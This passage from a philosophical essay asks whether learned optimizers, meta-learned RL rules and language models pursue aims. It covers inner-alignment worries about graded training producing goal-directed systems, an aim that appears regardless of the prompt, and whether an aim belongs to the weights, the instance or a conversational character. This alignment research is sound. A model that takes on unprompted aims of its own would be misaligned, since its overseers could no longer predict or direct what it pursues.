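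One objection is that graded training could reward habits. A model may learn to write tests before programs, and on familiar tasks this habit earns the same grades as a plan would. Habits and plans lead to different behavior once tasks vary, for example when the user has already supplied the tests and asks for a quick fix. It is unclear how much variety training needs before it favors plans over habits. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* read the 2019 work of Hubinger's group as claiming that systems of middling competence would be a mess of heuristics, and that only systems near the limit of competence would have a simple internal model built around a goal. Nobody knows how close current training comes to that limit.

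Graded training also favors a particular kind of pursuit. The tasks come with instructions, so training rewards finding ways to do what the prompt asks. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this "functional agency", meaning autonomy in the means to a specified goal, and distinguishes it from autonomy in generating goals. A model that is excellent at finding means may have no ability to generate goals. The argument's conclusion is only that selection can produce pursuit, so it covers both kinds of autonomy, but much of the worry about machines with aims is about systems that choose their own aims.

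### The learner, the network or the character

Premise 4 is about the in-context learner and the conclusion is about the transformer, so the argument needs a further step to connect them. For VeLO this step is trivial, because VeLO consists only of its update rule and the memory that each running copy keeps. If anything in VeLO pursued a low loss, it would be the update rule.

In a language model, the in-context learner is one part of a larger system, and the parts of a system need not share its goals. A woman looking for her keys uses edge-detecting cells in her eyes, but those cells don't want the keys. The whole system also need not aim at what its parts do. If some layers of a network reduce an inner loss on the examples in a prompt, it doesn't follow that the network as a whole aims to fit those examples well.

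Philosophers have begun to ask the same question about mental states in general. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the main candidates for what would have a language model's beliefs and desires. One is the model, defined by its architecture and weights. Another is a physical instance, such as one chip running the model. A third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever hardware runs each step. The paper adds two views based on personas, the instance-persona view and the model-persona view, and argues that neither is easy to dismiss.

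One way to decide whether an aim belongs to the weights, the chip, the virtual instance or a character is to see which of these it stays with when the others change. Suppose one user asks a model to collect as many apples as possible in a game, and another asks it to collect as few as possible. The weights are the same in both conversations and the aims are opposite, so neither aim belongs to the weights. They don't belong to the chip either, since one chip can serve both users. Each conversation has its own virtual instance, so the aims could belong to the instances. But a single user can also ask for a dialogue between a miser and a spendthrift, and then one conversation contains two opposed aims, which seem to belong to the characters.

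*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that such characters are real and have beliefs, desires and intentions. Its main argument, in the spirit of Dennett, is that ascribing mental states to the character helps predict and explain the conversation in a way that lower-level descriptions do not. Jonathan Birch has objected that a character can't have a continuous psychology if several different models take turns producing it, as commonly happens on platforms like ChatGPT. The paper replies that the character emerges in the conversation, which the user and one or more models keep going, and was never inside any one model.

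Readers also predict Sherlock Holmes by ascribing aims to him, which makes the standard look low. But Holmes's next sentence is already written, so a new obstacle can't change it. A character in a live conversation can respond to an obstacle the user has just invented, as a pursuer would. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the character's choices depend on a representation of the outcome.

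If the pursuer is a character, the argument's conclusion is true only indirectly, because outer training selected the weights, and the weights together with a prompt produce characters that training may never have scored. Graded training makes the connection more direct by making one character, the helpful assistant, appear in nearly every conversation. If an aim appeared whatever the prompt said, there would be good reason to attribute it to the model itself. The pull of the useless key is a small hint of such an aim, since the prompt contained no request for it. On any of these views, all the characters share the world model and the in-context learner, so the miser and the spendthrift can rely on the same knowledge of prices.

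### Systems between VeLO and a language model

VeLO and a large language model differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters, so systems between them are useful. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) places learned optimizers such as VeLO and in-context learners on one continuum, from systems into which people have built much of the learning algorithm to systems that acquire it from data. A system's position on this continuum is separate from how much it knows about the world, as Kirsch's own transformers show.

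Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, wanted a transformer that could learn almost any classification task from examples in its input. They made thousands of tasks from images of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by a random matrix and shuffled the labels, so the scrambled sevens might be labeled 2 in one task and 9 in another. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them. With more, it learned to identify which of its training tasks it was facing. With 8,192 or more, it began to learn tasks it had not been trained on.

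The result was a general-purpose learner. Trained only on scrambled digits and then given 99 labeled pictures of clothing, it classified the hundredth correctly 62% of the time. Gradient descent, updating a network after each example, reached 51%, and guessing would give 10%. But the scrambling that made the learner general also kept it from learning about images, and it scored only 19% on small color photographs of animals and vehicles.

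Kirsch and colleagues then gave the learner some knowledge by passing each image through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. They scrambled that network's features instead of the raw pixels and trained the transformer on digits as before. With 100 examples, its accuracy on the color photographs rose to about 45%.

This comes close to a direct experiment on the effect of a world model, because only the representations improve while the kind of learner and its objective stay the same. The learner did more than twice as well with better representations, but it still output labels that had no effect on the next picture. It became a better predictor without getting any closer to choosing outputs for their effects. So premise 3 can be true of a learner, even one that uses its representations heavily, without premise 4 being true.

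A second system has the opposite mixture. In reinforcement learning, a formula written by people, such as the TD error, normally determines how rewards change an agent's weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* replaced the whole formula with a rule that outer training found. The rule covers both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. *disco rl*, a Google DeepMind project page by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes a larger version. A meta-network takes an agent's rewards and predictions and outputs the loss that the agent minimizes. Some of those predictions have no assigned meaning at the start. Outer training adjusted the meta-network to improve the performance of a large population of agents, each in its own environment.

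The discovered rule matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks. A version from outer training on 57 Atari games also worked without adjustment in two other collections of games, and a version from 103 environments worked in unfamiliar ones, including NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the predictions with no assigned meanings had come to anticipate events such as large rewards, and how undecided the agent's later choices would be.

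Like VeLO, the discovered rule is a network that determines how another network learns, and outer training selected both for results that came many updates later. But the rule receives the reward itself, while VeLO receives only a trend, and the rule also works with predictions of future rewards. It therefore meets the weaker version of premise 1 better than VeLO does.

Whether the rule pursues reward again depends on what one counts as the pursuer. The agent makes the moves in a game, and its weights hold the knowledge of that game. The rule makes no moves, but it can train agents for games that are new to it. During learning, the pair behaves as a pursuer would, trying actions, detecting when they bring reward and changing course when they stop doing so. Neither part does this alone, because the rule can't act and the agent doesn't change without the rule. In a large transformer, the learning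 procedure and the knowledge also work together, but they share one set of weights, and nobody can yet separate them.

These cases suggest that the differences are ones of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly treats functional agency as a spectrum, which depends on how sophisticated a system's way of generating actions is, how good its model of outcomes is, and how well it adapts. A model of outcomes can consist of correlations, include the effects of actions, or extend to what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The spectrum leaves out thermostats, which can't adapt when their outputs stop having the usual effects, and includes robotic grippers that compensate when one finger responds poorly. VeLO probably belongs a little above the thermostat, because it had to cope with altered gradients in meta-training.

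A difference of degree can matter as much as a difference of kind. A system can have more or less of each ingredient of pursuit, but the ingredients work only in combination. Kirsch's transformer with the better features had knowledge but no effects to choose between, while VeLO had effects but too little information to support more than one candidate aim. Adding a world model therefore changes a great deal in a system whose outputs already have scored effects, and very little in one that only predicts.

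### What each account implies

The accounts of pursuit give different answers, and they differ on whether the world model is what separates the two systems. Dretske's account favors the transformer mainly because the transformer learns during use. An in-context learner can learn a connection between a cue and a score within a single prompt, much as the rat did with the tone and the food, whereas VeLO's connections were all in place before any run began.

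By contrast, a world model matters a lot for meeting Bennett's unity condition. A language model with tools might search the web, write a program and send an email to finish one task. Unlike VeLO's updates, these outputs have little in common except that task. In the table, "language model" means one that has had graded training and is working on a task.

| Account of pursuit | VeLO | Large language model | Does the world model matter? |
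|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: the system's own learning made a state guide behavior because of what it indicates | Mostly no, since meta-training fixed the connections | Possibly, when a prompt contains scores | A little; learning during use matters more |
| The system uses a representation of the outcome to choose | No, unless someone finds an estimate of the final loss | Open; edits have shown it for narrow cases such as rhymes | Yes, it is a requirement |
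| Dennett: ascribing the aim predicts behavior | Yes, as a shorthand within its usual range | Yes, usually for the character in the conversation | Indirectly, by making the aim more definite |
| Bennett: the aim unites varied behavior that no mechanism unites | Hardly | Yes, in tasks that need many different means | Yes, by supplying the variety |
| Millikan: a function fixed by past selection | A function, to lower the final loss, but no desire | Functions, to predict text and earn good grades; a desire only with a suitable inner representation | Not for the function, but for the desire |
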